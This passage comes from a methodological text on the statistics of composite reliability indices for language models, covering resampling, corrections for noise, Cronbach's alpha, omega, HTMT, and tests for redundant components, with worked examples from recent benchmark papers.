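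When each model has a row for every dataset, the rows from one model may not be independent. Faghih and colleagues have 52 rows, from 13 models on four benchmarks. If all 52 were independent, a correlation of 0.50 would have an interval from 0.26 to 0.68. With 13 independent rows, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.82. The correct interval probably lies between these two, and is closer to the second if each model behaves similarly on all four benchmarks. The analyst can account for this by resampling whole models and keeping all four rows of each one. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) resamples this way for correlations across 26–29 models.

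Different models aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or a base architecture. The analyst can therefore resample whole families, but this requires a fair number of families. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) used the bootstrap for 16 families of datasets, but for six families of algorithms it left out one family at a time and checked whether the result changed.

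Leaving out one family at a time can miss a problem that two families cause together. In Salla and colleagues' table, the correlation between robustness and uncertainty depends heavily on Falcon-7B and LLaMA-3-7B. Because these two models come from different developers, removing any one developer's models leaves at least one of them in the data, and the correlation stays between 0.82 and 0.94. A scatter plot would show how much the correlation depends on the two models.

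### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in the scores makes two components look more different than they are. Even if two tests measure exactly the same property, random errors move models up on one and down on the other, which lowers the correlation. Charles Spearman's correction from 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

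If two components have an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, their correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.60/√0.42, or about 0.93. A designer who saw only the observed correlation might keep both components as distinct measures, although they would rank the models almost identically without that error.

The reliabilities have to cover the same sources of error as the scores. If the choice of judge also affects the scores, reliability measured only across runs will be too high. The correction raises a correlation of 0.60 to only 0.65 if both components have Kishore's reliability of 0.93, but to 0.81 if both have a reliability of 0.74.

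The uncertainty from having few models remains after the correction. For an observed correlation of 0.60 over ten models, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89. Dividing both ends by √0.42 gives −0.07 to 1.38, even if we treat the reliabilities as exact. The upper end is impossible for a correlation, and the interval is too wide for us to tell whether the components are redundant.

Corrected values above 1 also occur when the estimated reliabilities are too low. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) corrected correlations between two measures of how hard training images are for a model, separately for 100 image classes of about 500 images each. 70 of the corrected values were above 1 or below −1. Cutting such values back to 1 would hide the failure and suggest perfect overlap.

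Their alternative is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2 and 20 units, the method made no correction 94% of the time. With 500 units, it usually made the correction and more than halved the average squared error. Few indices cover even 50 models, so making no correction will often be the right decision when a component is noisy.

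Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two components are independent, which is often false when both come from the same run. For example, accuracy retained and flip rate both use the answers to the original wording, so chance errors in those answers affect both. Shared errors can raise the observed correlation, and the correction then enlarges it further. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. To avoid this, the tester can calculate the two components from separate runs, or from separate halves of the questions if the same questions could cause shared errors.

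### Reporting design choices separately

Asking more questions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help decide whether robustness should count for 30% or 50% of an index, because that weight is chosen rather than estimated from a sample. Messing therefore separates noise that averaging can reduce from sensitivity to deliberate choices, and recommends reporting that sensitivity alongside the score.

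Harness settings can belong to either group. Li and Ni suggest that the analyst decide before seeing the data, averaging over a setting if its values are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name one, and otherwise reporting the result for each value separately. Option order is usually interchangeable, but the number of worked examples in the prompt is not. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal.

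For weights, the designer can choose a plausible range in advance, recalculate the ranking for every combination in it and report each model's best and worst rank. Here are the results for Salla and colleagues' printed components, with each of the three weights between 20% and 50%:

| Model | Rank with equal weights | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 2–3 |
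| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 4–5 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 5 | 5–6 |
| Gemma 2 | 6 | 4–6 |
| Kimi K2 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 9 | 9 |
| Falcon-7B | 10 | 10 |

DeepSeek R1 overtakes Qwen3-235B in about 23% of the weight combinations, mostly those that give uncertainty a low weight. That percentage depends on the range of weights chosen and isn't the probability that DeepSeek is more reliable. The single ranks for Mistral-8x22B and Kimi K2 don't make their positions certain, because the table holds the measured scores fixed. A column of bootstrap rank intervals at equal weights would show the sampling error. It should stay separate from the range over weights, because sampling error remains even when a buyer knows which component matters most and can choose the weights.

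## Testing internal consistency

A score is internally consistent if its parts tend to rank the models in the same order. A designer can test this within each component, where the parts are individual questions, and across the index, where the parts are the components. Within a component, a model that is stable on half the questions should also be stable on the other half. Agreement at one level doesn't imply agreement at the other. For example, a paraphrase test and a citation test could each rank the models almost identically on odd- and even-numbered questions, even if the two tests' rankings were unrelated.

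Psychologists developed the usual statistics for tables with one row per person. In an index, each row is a model, but many published coefficients for language models use other rows. Ye and colleagues describe how researchers often treat one model as a population by giving it many personas or wordings and counting each set of answers as a respondent. A coefficient calculated this way describes how one model's answers relate to each other. It doesn't show whether an index ranks different models consistently.

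### Cronbach's alpha

The most common coefficient is Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach popularised in 1951. For a score with k parts, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of their total)

If the parts are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the variance of the total is larger than that sum, and alpha is positive. The factor k/(k − 1) makes alpha equal 1 when all the parts are identical.

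The earlier example of three models and four questions shows how this works within a component. The variances of the four questions are 0.07, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.07, for a sum of 0.22. The models' totals are 3.2, 2.4 and 1.6, with a variance of 0.64. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 0.22/0.64) = 0.875, the same as the generalizability coefficient for that table. The two coefficients are always equal when every model answers the same questions and the only source of error is the choice of questions.

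*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* recounts that Cronbach interpreted alpha as an estimate of the correlation between two tests drawn at random from the same pool of questions. This interpretation makes sense for a paraphrase test, because the designer can write more questions of the same kind. It makes less sense for an index, because calibration, robustness and uncertainty are not obviously random draws from a single pool.

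A component can have a high alpha even when a problem affects all its questions. If one prompt template suits a model, the model does better on every question, and this raises alpha just as a real strength would. Ye and colleagues report that models' answers to multiple-choice personality tests often have an alpha above 0.8, but that the models give different results on an equivalent version of the test. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring how much of the benchmark leaked into the training data.

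### Alpha for the Composite Reliability Score

The same formula can test whether the three components of Salla and colleagues' index agree across their ten models. The variances of the printed components add up to 0.1179, and the variance of the models' totals is 0.2522, so

α = 3/2 × (1 − 0.1179/0.2522) = 0.80

There is also a standardized alpha, which puts every component on the same scale first. It depends only on the number of components and their average correlation, r̄:

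standardized α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

Calibration correlates at 0.97 with robustness and 0.93 with uncertainty, and robustness and uncertainty correlate at 0.90. The average correlation is 0.93, which gives a standardized alpha of 0.98.

The two results differ because the calibration scores are much more spread out than the others. Most of their variance has no matching covariance in the total, which lowers alpha just as disagreement between the columns would. With spreads this unequal, raw alpha could not exceed 0.82 even if all three columns were perfectly correlated, so a value of 0.80 means that the columns agree almost perfectly but their scales are badly matched.

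Changing only the scale of the calibration column gives a wide range of values:

| Scale of calibration | Standard deviation of calibration | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| From the stated formula | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 1 − error | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| All three components as z-scores | 1 | 0.98 |

Alpha is low in the third row for the opposite reason. The calibration column hardly varies, so it adds little covariance, but it still counts as a third component. Robustness and uncertainty alone would have an alpha of 0.93.

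Raw alpha describes the index as the designer calculates it, while standardized alpha describes how well the columns agree. Both are worth reporting, along with the correlations. A big gap between the two alphas is also a sign that the components have unequal effective weights.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. Without LLaMA-3-7B and Falcon-7B, the average correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.64, raw alpha falls to 0.73 and standardized alpha falls to 0.84. Like G, alpha is higher when the group includes a few very weak models.

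Alpha can also be negative, often because the designer forgot to reverse a component. If calibration error were left unreversed, so that lower was better, the standardized alpha of this index would be −3.0. Negative correlations can also be real, for instance if training that makes models resist attacks also makes them cite fewer sources.

### The number of parts

Alpha rises with the number of parts even if they agree no better. The table shows standardized alpha for different average correlations:

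| Average correlation | 3 parts | 4 parts | 12 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Alpha rises with the number of parts. This is reasonable for an estimate of reliability, because errors partly cancel in a longer test, but it makes alpha a misleading measure of how similar the parts are. A component with 100 questions will nearly always have a higher alpha than an index with four components, so the two values aren't comparable. A designer could also raise the alpha of an index from 0.63 to 0.84 by splitting each of its four components into three, if the average correlation stayed at 0.30.

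A long test can have a high alpha even if it measures several unrelated things. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated alpha for hypothetical tests with different numbers of items and dimensions. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, quotes two of the results for tests with three independent dimensions, where items within each dimension correlate at 0.30. Alpha is 0.28 for a six-item test and 0.64 for an 18-item test. The same calculation gives 0.75 for a 30-item test.

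The average correlation between components doesn't depend on their number, so it is better for comparing indices of different sizes. It can still hide the pattern, because three correlations of 0.30 have the same average as one of 0.90 and two of 0. If an index has only a few components, the designer can report every correlation.

### McDonald's omega

Alpha equals the reliability of a total only if every part reflects the common property equally strongly and the errors are independent. Otherwise it is usually too low. McDonald's omega, named after the psychometrician Roderick McDonald, allows the parts to differ. It starts from a model of each score:

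score = baseline + loading × common factor + remainder

The common factor is whatever makes the parts rise and fall together, and the loading shows how strongly one part reflects it. If the factor has a variance of 1, omega is the share of the total's variance that comes from it:

ω = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of the remainders' variances]

Suppose four standardized components have loadings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The loadings add up to 2.4, and 2.4² is 5.76. Each remainder has a variance of 1 minus the squared loading, and these variances add up to 2.36. Omega is 5.76/(5.76 + 2.36), or 0.71, while alpha is 0.68.

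The Stanford AIMS Lab prefers omega for AI benchmarks because often only a few questions are hard enough to separate the leading models. *Best Alternatives to Cronbach's Alpha Reliability in Realistic Conditions* (Trizano-Hermosilla and Alvarado, 2016) compared the coefficients on simulated data with a single common factor and found omega the better choice throughout. However, omega requires estimates of the loadings, and these estimates are unreliable with few models.

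Salla and colleagues' index is a good example. With three components, each squared loading follows directly from the correlations. For calibration, it is

0.97 × 0.93 / 0.90 ≈ 1.004 (from unrounded correlations)

A standardized loading can't exceed 1, because the factor would then explain more than all of calibration's variance. Such impossible results are common in small samples. Setting the loading to 1 gives an omega of about 0.99 for the index as printed, compared with an alpha of 0.80. The mismatched scales don't affect omega the way they affect alpha, but this omega is only a rough guide because the loading had to be set to 1.

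Three components are also too few to test whether one factor is enough. The model estimates three loadings from three correlations, so one factor will usually reproduce the correlations exactly, whatever the components measure. Four components give six correlations for four loadings, so a test is possible, although it would have little power with ten models.

### One property or several

A high alpha does not prove that the parts of an index measure the same thing, although many researchers treat it as proof. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* (Sijtsma, 2009) shows this with three constructed tests, each with six items of equal variance. In the first test, the items form three unrelated pairs. In the second, they form two unrelated groups of three, and in the third, all six are equally related. All three tests have an alpha of 0.53, because alpha depends on the sum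 of the covariances and not on how they are distributed among the items.

In an index, the three pairs could be two paraphrase tests, two citation tests and two attack tests. Doubling the number of items in Sijtsma's example raises alpha to 0.77 in all three cases. A low alpha doesn't show that a test has several factors, either. Sijtsma also gives tests with exactly one common factor whose alpha ranges from 0.20 to 0.90, depending on how strong the factor is.

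Sijtsma recommended replacing alpha with the greatest lower bound, the smallest reliability that is compatible with the observed covariances. Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, agreed with his criticism but preferred two versions of omega. Omega total counts the variance from all common factors, including those that only some items share. Omega hierarchical counts only the variance from a general factor that all the items share. Their values for Sijtsma's three tests, worked out here from the correlations, are:

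| Structure of the six items | Alpha | Omega total | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs, correlation 0.80 within each | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Two groups of three, correlation 0.40 within each | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One group of six, correlation 0.16 throughout | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The first test has the most repeatable total but no general factor. Designers who claim that an index reflects one property should therefore report omega hierarchical. To estimate it, they need several tests of each kind and far more models than most indices cover.

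Some critics wanted to abandon alpha because its assumption of equal loadings almost never holds. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) replied in *Part II* that a value known to be too low is still useful, but only as a cautious estimate of reliability. Responding to further comments later that year, they argued in *Rejoinder* (2021) that the choice of coefficient matters little if the test is well constructed.

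Neither side's preferred coefficient can show what the common factor represents. Even if omega hierarchical were 0.95, the factor could be robustness, general capability or a tendency to answer in the format the grader expects. Only comparisons with outside measures can distinguish these possibilities.

### Reflective and formative indices

Only a reflective index needs evidence of internal consistency. If its components hardly correlate, either they don't share a cause or noise in the measurements hides the correlation. The designer can check for noise with the reliability estimates from the error analysis. If the components are measured precisely and still don't correlate, the designer shouldn't present the index as a measure of a single property.

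The questionnaire-building guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* don't require internal consistency of indices without an underlying factor. Each component of a formative index can still be a reflective test. An index might combine paraphrase stability and citation support without expecting them to correlate, but scores on the questions within the paraphrase test should correlate with each other.

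A low alpha also doesn't mean that a formative index is imprecise. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the deliberately absurd example of adding up people's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three are nearly unrelated, so alpha is close to 0, but measuring the same people again would give almost the same totals.

The designer can find the reliability of such an index by comparing its error variance with its total variance. Suppose three unrelated components each have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and standard errors of 3, 3 and 9 points. The variance of their sum is 300 and its error variance is 9 + 9 + 81 = 99, so the reliability is 1 − 99/300 = 0.67, whereas alpha would be 0.

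A very high alpha can be a warning for both kinds of index. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* suggests treating values above 0.90 with suspicion, because they often come from near-identical items. In a robustness index, these items could be several paraphrase tests that differ only in name, and the designer can check for this by removing one component at a time. A very high alpha could also mean that every component mostly tracks general capability.

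Salla and colleagues write that individual measures of reliability often lead to conflicting conclusions, but their own three components have a standardized alpha of 0.98, which means they conflict very little.

### The 0.70 convention

Researchers often call an alpha of 0.70 or more acceptable, a rule they usually trace to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally accepted 0.70 for the early stages of research but recommended at least 0.90 when important decisions depend on individual scores. A buyer choosing between models is closer to the second case.

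The threshold is also much easier to reach with more components. Four components need an average correlation of 0.37 to reach 0.70, twelve need 0.16 and 100 need only 0.02. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) nevertheless applies a fixed table of labels, in which 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", to omega values from 100 repeated verdicts by the same judge model. Under the paper's formula, a judge could be rated "acceptable" even if any two of its runs hardly correlated.

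Most indices cover too few models to establish whether their alpha is above or below the threshold. For example, if an index with four components has an alpha of 0.70 across ten models, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.92. This interval assumes that the components have similar variances and correlations.

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) relied on the convention. They gave each of four language models a 13-question survey 500 times and treated each run as a respondent. The survey was about Amazon's product recommendations and covered usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy. They describe an alpha above 0.70 as acceptable and as a sign that the questions measure the same underlying concept, but Sijtsma's example rules out that second inference.

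GPT-4o's values ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. LLaMA-2 fell below the threshold on ease of use (0.68) and intention to buy (0.41). Ease of use had four questions, while usefulness had five. A fifth ease-of-use question of the same quality would have raised 0.68 to 0.73, which is above the threshold.

The procedure may also have contributed to the high values. Each run started with a random answer to a random question, and the prompt for every later question included the answers so far. A model could therefore get a high alpha by matching its earlier answers. *A Comparison of Modern and Popular Approaches to Calculating Reliability* notes that alpha can be too high when errors are correlated, which is likely with this design. An index has the same problem if two of its components use the same run of the original questions.

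Li and colleagues also report composite reliability, which uses the same formula as omega, and say that every model passes 0.70. They report 0.90 for LLaMA-2's intention to buy, but their published loadings (0.68, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.48) give 0.69. Even 0.69 is probably too high, because their method estimates each question's loading from a total that includes that question. Alpha for the same four questions is 0.41, which implies an average correlation of 0.15 between them.

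## Testing whether components duplicate one another

Two components can overlap so much that the second adds almost nothing. An index that gives them equal weights then counts the same property twice. *Chapter 6 Weights*, which covers the weighting of 27 indicators in an index of inclusive growth, calls this "double counting". In an index of language models, overlap has three main causes:

- One formula contains the other. For example, an efficiency score that gives no credit for wrong answers is partly an accuracy score.
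- Both components use the same extracted answers. If the grading software can't read a model's replies, the model loses points for accuracy, consistency and robustness at once.
- A third property drives both. Larger models may cope better with both paraphrases and attacks, even if the two tests share no questions or software.

The designer needs to know what causes the overlap as well as how much there is, because a better formula can fix only the first of the three problems.

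### An index with six dimensions

Senol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) built an index in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* that is useful for trying out the tests, because they report its correlations and changed their scoring method between two versions of the paper. They evaluated seven models, which were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2.

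Each model answered 975 questions: 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 225 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 250 yes/no questions from StrategyQA that take several steps of reasoning, and 250 questions that the researchers wrote. Some of the researchers' questions contain deliberate contradictions, such as a premise that whales are fish. The temperature was 0.7, so answers could vary between runs.

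The index has six components:

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of final answers that are right |
| Consistency | Share of matching pairs among the answers from three runs |
| Robustness | Share of originally right answers that stay right under three rewordings |
| Local coherence | 1 minus the share of neighbouring reasoning steps that a classifier labels contradictory |
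| Efficiency | Harmonic mean of correctness and brevity, calculated for each question |
| Stability | Similarity in meaning between the written reasoning from three runs |

The index is a weighted average of its six components, with seven sets of weights for different uses, such as medical triage or running a model on a small device.

### Reading the formulas

The cheapest test for overlap is to read the formulas, which needs no data. For each question, let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be its brevity on a scale from 0 to 1. Efficiency is the harmonic mean, 2cb/(c + b). A wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 2b/(1 + b), so for a whole test

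efficiency = correctness × average of 2b/(1 + b) over the right answers

Efficiency therefore contains correctness as a factor and can never exceed it. Dividing by correctness leaves only the part about brevity. For the four models whose scores appear in the text of the later version, this reverses much of the order:

| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Efficiency / correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
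| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.783 | 0.643 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.674 | 0.582 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.719 | 0.540 | 0.75 |
| Phi-2 | 0.426 | 0.395 | 0.93 |

Phi-2 has the lowest efficiency of the four but the highest brevity score. Even the last column doesn't show which model is cheapest to run, because the later version scales brevity by each model's shortest and longest replies. A model that always writes 200 to 250 tokens could get the same brevity score as one that writes 20 to 25.

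Robustness has a weaker link to correctness. It counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that got only 40% right could still score 100%. The link arises because some correct answers are lucky guesses, which the model may get wrong after rewording. Suppose one model knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes/no questions and another knows 80, and both guess the rest, guessing again after rewording. On average, the first gets 70 right and keeps 55 of them, for a robustness of 79%. The second gets 90 right and keeps 85, for 94%. The more accurate model looks more robust, even though wording doesn't affect what either model knows.

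Consistency also can't vary independently of correctness. If a model is right on 95% of the questions in each of two runs, its answers must match on at least 90% of them. If it is right on only 50%, its answers could match on anywhere from 0 to 100%. The two components are therefore likely to correlate somewhat in any group that includes very accurate models.

### Correlations before and after a correction

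The next test is to correlate every pair of components. Senol and colleagues do this over 28 rows, one for each model on each dataset. These are the results from the later version:

| | Correctness | Consistency | Efficiency | Robustness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.928 | | | | |
| Efficiency | 0.917 | 0.874 | | | |
| Robustness | 0.627 | 0.634 | 0.566 | | |
| Stability | 0.573 | 0.458 | 0.548 | 0.637 | |
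| Local coherence | −0.083 | −0.054 | 0.001 | −0.229 | −0.262 |

Correctness, consistency and efficiency are nearly interchangeable. Local coherence does not correlate significantly with any other component. The 28 rows come from only seven models, so all of these figures are less precise than a sample of 28 suggests.

The components overlapped much less in the earlier version. Correctness and consistency correlated at only 0.160, and 11 of the 15 pairs were below 0.50, the researchers' limit for acceptable separation. They concluded that the components were largely non-redundant. In the later version, only six pairs are below 0.50, and five of those involve local coherence.

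The difference comes mainly from how the software compared answers. The earlier version calculated consistency from the full text of the replies, so "8" and "John has 8 apples" would count as different answers. The later version first extracts the final answer from each reply, and it uses the same extraction procedure for correctness, consistency and robustness.

The problem was visible in the earlier table of results, where Claude answered 99.6% of the MMLU questions correctly but had a consistency of 0.376. If it was equally accurate on every run, any two runs must have given the same letter on at least 99.2% of the questions. The consistency column was mostly measuring variation in phrasing, so its low correlation with correctness in the earlier version was not evidence that consistency and correctness are distinct.

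Senol and colleagues attribute the new correlation of 0.928 to the shared extraction step, which is plausible because unreadable replies can lower several scores together. Suppose a model always gives the right answer, but the software fails to read a random fifth of its replies and counts them as failures. Its correctness and robustness both fall to 80%, and its consistency falls to 64% because both replies in a pair have to be readable. But accurate models would also tend to be consistent if the extraction were perfect, so the shared step probably explains only part of the correlation. To separate the two effects, a designer could mark a sample of replies by hand and recalculate the correlation, or publish each model's share of unreadable replies.

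Shared grading can also create overlap between entirely different tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 after excluding some that barely separated the models and others with formatting problems. They then predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept, such as reasoning or refusal, and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model.

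A shared format predicted a higher correlation more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers sorted benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. If one judge model grades two components of an index, a designer should therefore regrade at least one by another method before concluding that they measure the same property.

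### Partial correlations

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two components would correlate among models with the same value on a third. For components x and y and a third variable z, it is

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation that x and y would have if z were their only link. In the later version, robustness and efficiency correlate at 0.566. They correlate with correctness at 0.627 and 0.917, and the product of those two figures is 0.575. The partial correlation is therefore

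(0.566 − 0.575) / √[(1 − 0.627²)(1 − 0.917²)] = −0.009 / 0.311 = −0.029

Robustness and efficiency are almost uncorrelated once correctness is held constant. Holding correctness constant also lowers the correlation between consistency and efficiency from 0.874 to 0.153, and the correlation between consistency and robustness from 0.634 to 0.179.

Senol and colleagues conclude that the components in each of these pairs both depend on correctness but do not duplicate each other. That is right for each pair, but it doesn't rule out duplication in the index as a whole. If correctness accounts for most of what consistency and efficiency have in common, an index that includes all three will count correctness three times.

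Correctness doesn't explain every high correlation. Robustness and stability still correlate at 0.44 after controlling for it with the same formula. Both compare a model's behaviour across several replies, so part of the remaining correlation may reflect a real tendency to behave consistently.

The result also depends on how well the test measures the third variable. If correctness scores are noisy, controlling for them removes only part of the influence of true correctness, so two components can stay correlated even if correctness is their only real link. A partial correlation near zero can also be imprecise. The interval around −0.029 would run from about −0.40 to 0.35 if the 28 rows were independent, which they are not.

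### Variance inflation and factor analysis

A component can be redundant without closely matching any other single component. Suppose an index includes two uncorrelated scores with equal variances, plus their average. The average correlates with each score at only 0.71, but the two scores together determine it exactly.

To detect this kind of overlap, the designer predicts each component from all the others by linear regression and records R², the share of its variance that they predict. The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), so a component that the others can't predict has a factor of 1. Common warning levels are 5 and 10, which correspond to an R² of 0.80 and 0.90. For the later version, the printed correlations give these values:

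| Component | Variance predicted by the other five | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 92% | 12.4 |
| Consistency | 89% | 9.0 |
| Efficiency | 86% | 6.9 |
| Robustness | 57% | 2.3 |
| Stability | 56% | 2.3 |
| Local coherence | 13% | 1.2 |

The first three components share most of their variance, so removing one would lower the variance inflation factors of the other two. A designer should therefore remove one component at a time and recalculate the factors, rather than delete every component above the threshold at once.

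This test needs many rows. With 28 independent rows, five unrelated columns of random numbers would predict about 19% of a sixth column's variance by chance, so the 13% for local coherence is no evidence of overlap. With only seven rows, one per model, they would predict about 83% by chance. Variance inflation factors would therefore be close to meaningless for most published indices, which cover few models.

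Factor analysis estimates how many common factors could have produced the correlations. A quick version uses principal components, the weighted sums of the columns that capture the most variation. For these six columns, the first principal component captures 63% of the total variance and correlates at 0.73 or more with every column except local coherence (−0.18). The second captures another 19% and mostly reflects local coherence.

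Senol and colleagues also describe two groups, but they divide the components differently. They put correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency in an outcome group, because these depend on final answers, and stability and local coherence in a reasoning group, because these depend on the written steps. Statistically, though, stability belongs with the outcome group, because its correlations with those components range from 0.46 to 0.64, while its correlation with local coherence is −0.26.

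### Using several tests of each component

With several tests of each component, a designer can compare correlations within components to correlations between them. If three paraphrase tests agree with one another no better than they agree with three tests of resistance to attacks, the two components are hard to tell apart. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, turns this comparison into a number:

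HTMT = average correlation between the components / √(average correlation within x × average correlation within y)

The ratio estimates how strongly the components would correlate if the individual tests had no noise, so a value near 1 suggests that they measure the same thing. Researchers usually treat values above 0.85 as too much overlap, although some set the limit at 0.90.

The earlier version of Senol and colleagues' paper prints every component separately for each dataset, so the four datasets can serve as four tests, with the seven models as rows. Correctness on one dataset correlates with correctness on another at 0.85 on average. For robustness the average is 0.96, and between correctness and robustness it is 0.83. The ratio is

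0.83 / √(0.85 × 0.96) = 0.92

This ratio is above both limits, although the ordinary correlation between correctness and robustness in that version was only 0.783. It is lower because its 28 rows mix differences between models and between datasets, and because it doesn't correct for noise. But the ratio comes from only seven models, two of which are much weaker than the others. A designer should resample the models to get an interval for the ratio. If the interval includes 1, the designer can't rule out that the components are identical.

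Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) point out in *HTMT2* that the ratio assumes every test reflects its component equally strongly, which is unlikely in most studies. Their revised version relaxes this assumption by using geometric instead of arithmetic means. Either version works poorly if the tests of one component barely correlate with one another, because the denominator is then close to zero.

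A high ratio can also come from the way models respond, even if the questions differ. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer questionnaires as simulated people. On average, 67% of the subscale pairs within a questionnaire were above the 0.85 limit. The response logs suggest this happened because models took a persona, such as a hard-working employee, and rated it highly on everything, and because they tended to reuse a rating they had chosen early on. Asking a model about several components in one conversation could create the same problem, which a designer could check for by testing each component in a separate conversation.

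### Failures on the same questions

All the tests so far compare scores for whole models or datasets. Two components can correlate almost perfectly across models and still detect different failures, because weak models fail more often on both. If both components use the same set of questions, a designer can check whether a model fails the same questions on each.

Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 questions when they contain typos and 20 when they are paraphrased. If the failures were unrelated, it would fail about four questions in both tests. If it fails 16 in both, the tests mostly find the same weak points. The designer can judge how high that overlap is by running the paraphrase test twice. If the two paraphrase runs share 17 failures, the typo test finds almost nothing that a second paraphrase run would miss. If the typo test instead shared only six failures with either run, the tests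 would clearly be different.

Hard questions complicate this test because the model is likely to fail them whatever the alteration, which puts them on both lists. One solution is to count shared failures separately for easy, medium and hard questions, using the other models' results to measure difficulty. Another is to look only at questions the model reliably gets right in their original form.

Desai and colleagues use answers to individual questions, and their method also works for benchmarks with different questions. They assume that a model's chance of getting a question right depends only on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimate this chance twice, first with one ability per model across both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hold back a fifth of the answers and check which version predicts them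 better. They again measure prediction with AUROC, where 0.5 means random guessing.

Using separate abilities raised AUROC by 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Treating knowledge and reasoning as different abilities therefore gave no special advantage. The largest gain, 0.062, was for pairs of one refusal benchmark, which tests whether models turn down harmful requests, and one over-refusal benchmark, which tests whether they wrongly turn down harmless ones. For pairs of refusal benchmarks, the gain was 0.021.

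The 0.062 may overstate how distinct refusal and over-refusal are. Models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other, and a single shared ability can't represent an inverse relation. Even two perfectly negatively correlated tests would look distinct by this method. A designer should therefore reverse the scores of one component in any negatively correlated pair before using it.

### Dropping a component

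The most practical test is to remove one component, recalculate the index and see whether the ranking changes. Salla and colleagues' Composite Reliability Score combines calibration, robustness and uncertainty. Averaging the published component scores without robustness leaves all ten models in the same order. Leaving out uncertainty instead puts DeepSeek R1 above Qwen3-235B, and leaving out calibration moves Gemma 2 from sixth place to a tie for third.

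Robustness can still be a useful component, even though the well-calibrated models among these ten also happen to be robust. An index without it would give too high a score to a new model that was well calibrated but fragile, and a buyer may want to detect exactly that kind of model. A component is only safe to drop for models similar to those already tested.

Designers of questionnaires often use a different criterion and delete whichever item raises Cronbach's alpha most. Standardized alpha for Senol and colleagues' six components, calculated from the later correlations, is 0.81. Deleting each component in turn gives:

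| Component deleted | Standardized alpha of the other five |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 |
| Efficiency | 0.70 |
| Consistency | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.76 |
| Stability | 0.78 |
| Local coherence | 0.91 |

A designer who deleted components to raise alpha would remove the one that can't be predicted from the others and keep three that are almost copies of one another. Alpha after deletion is useful for finding a faulty question in a test of one property, but not for removing duplicates.

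### Why seven sets of weights gave almost one ranking

Overlap also explains why changing the weights has little effect here, as it did for Salla and colleagues' index. In the later version, six of the seven sets of weights rank the models in the same order: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and Phi-2. In the earlier version, DeepSeek ranged from second to fifth place, and the researchers presented such changes in rank as a main reason to use several sets of weights.

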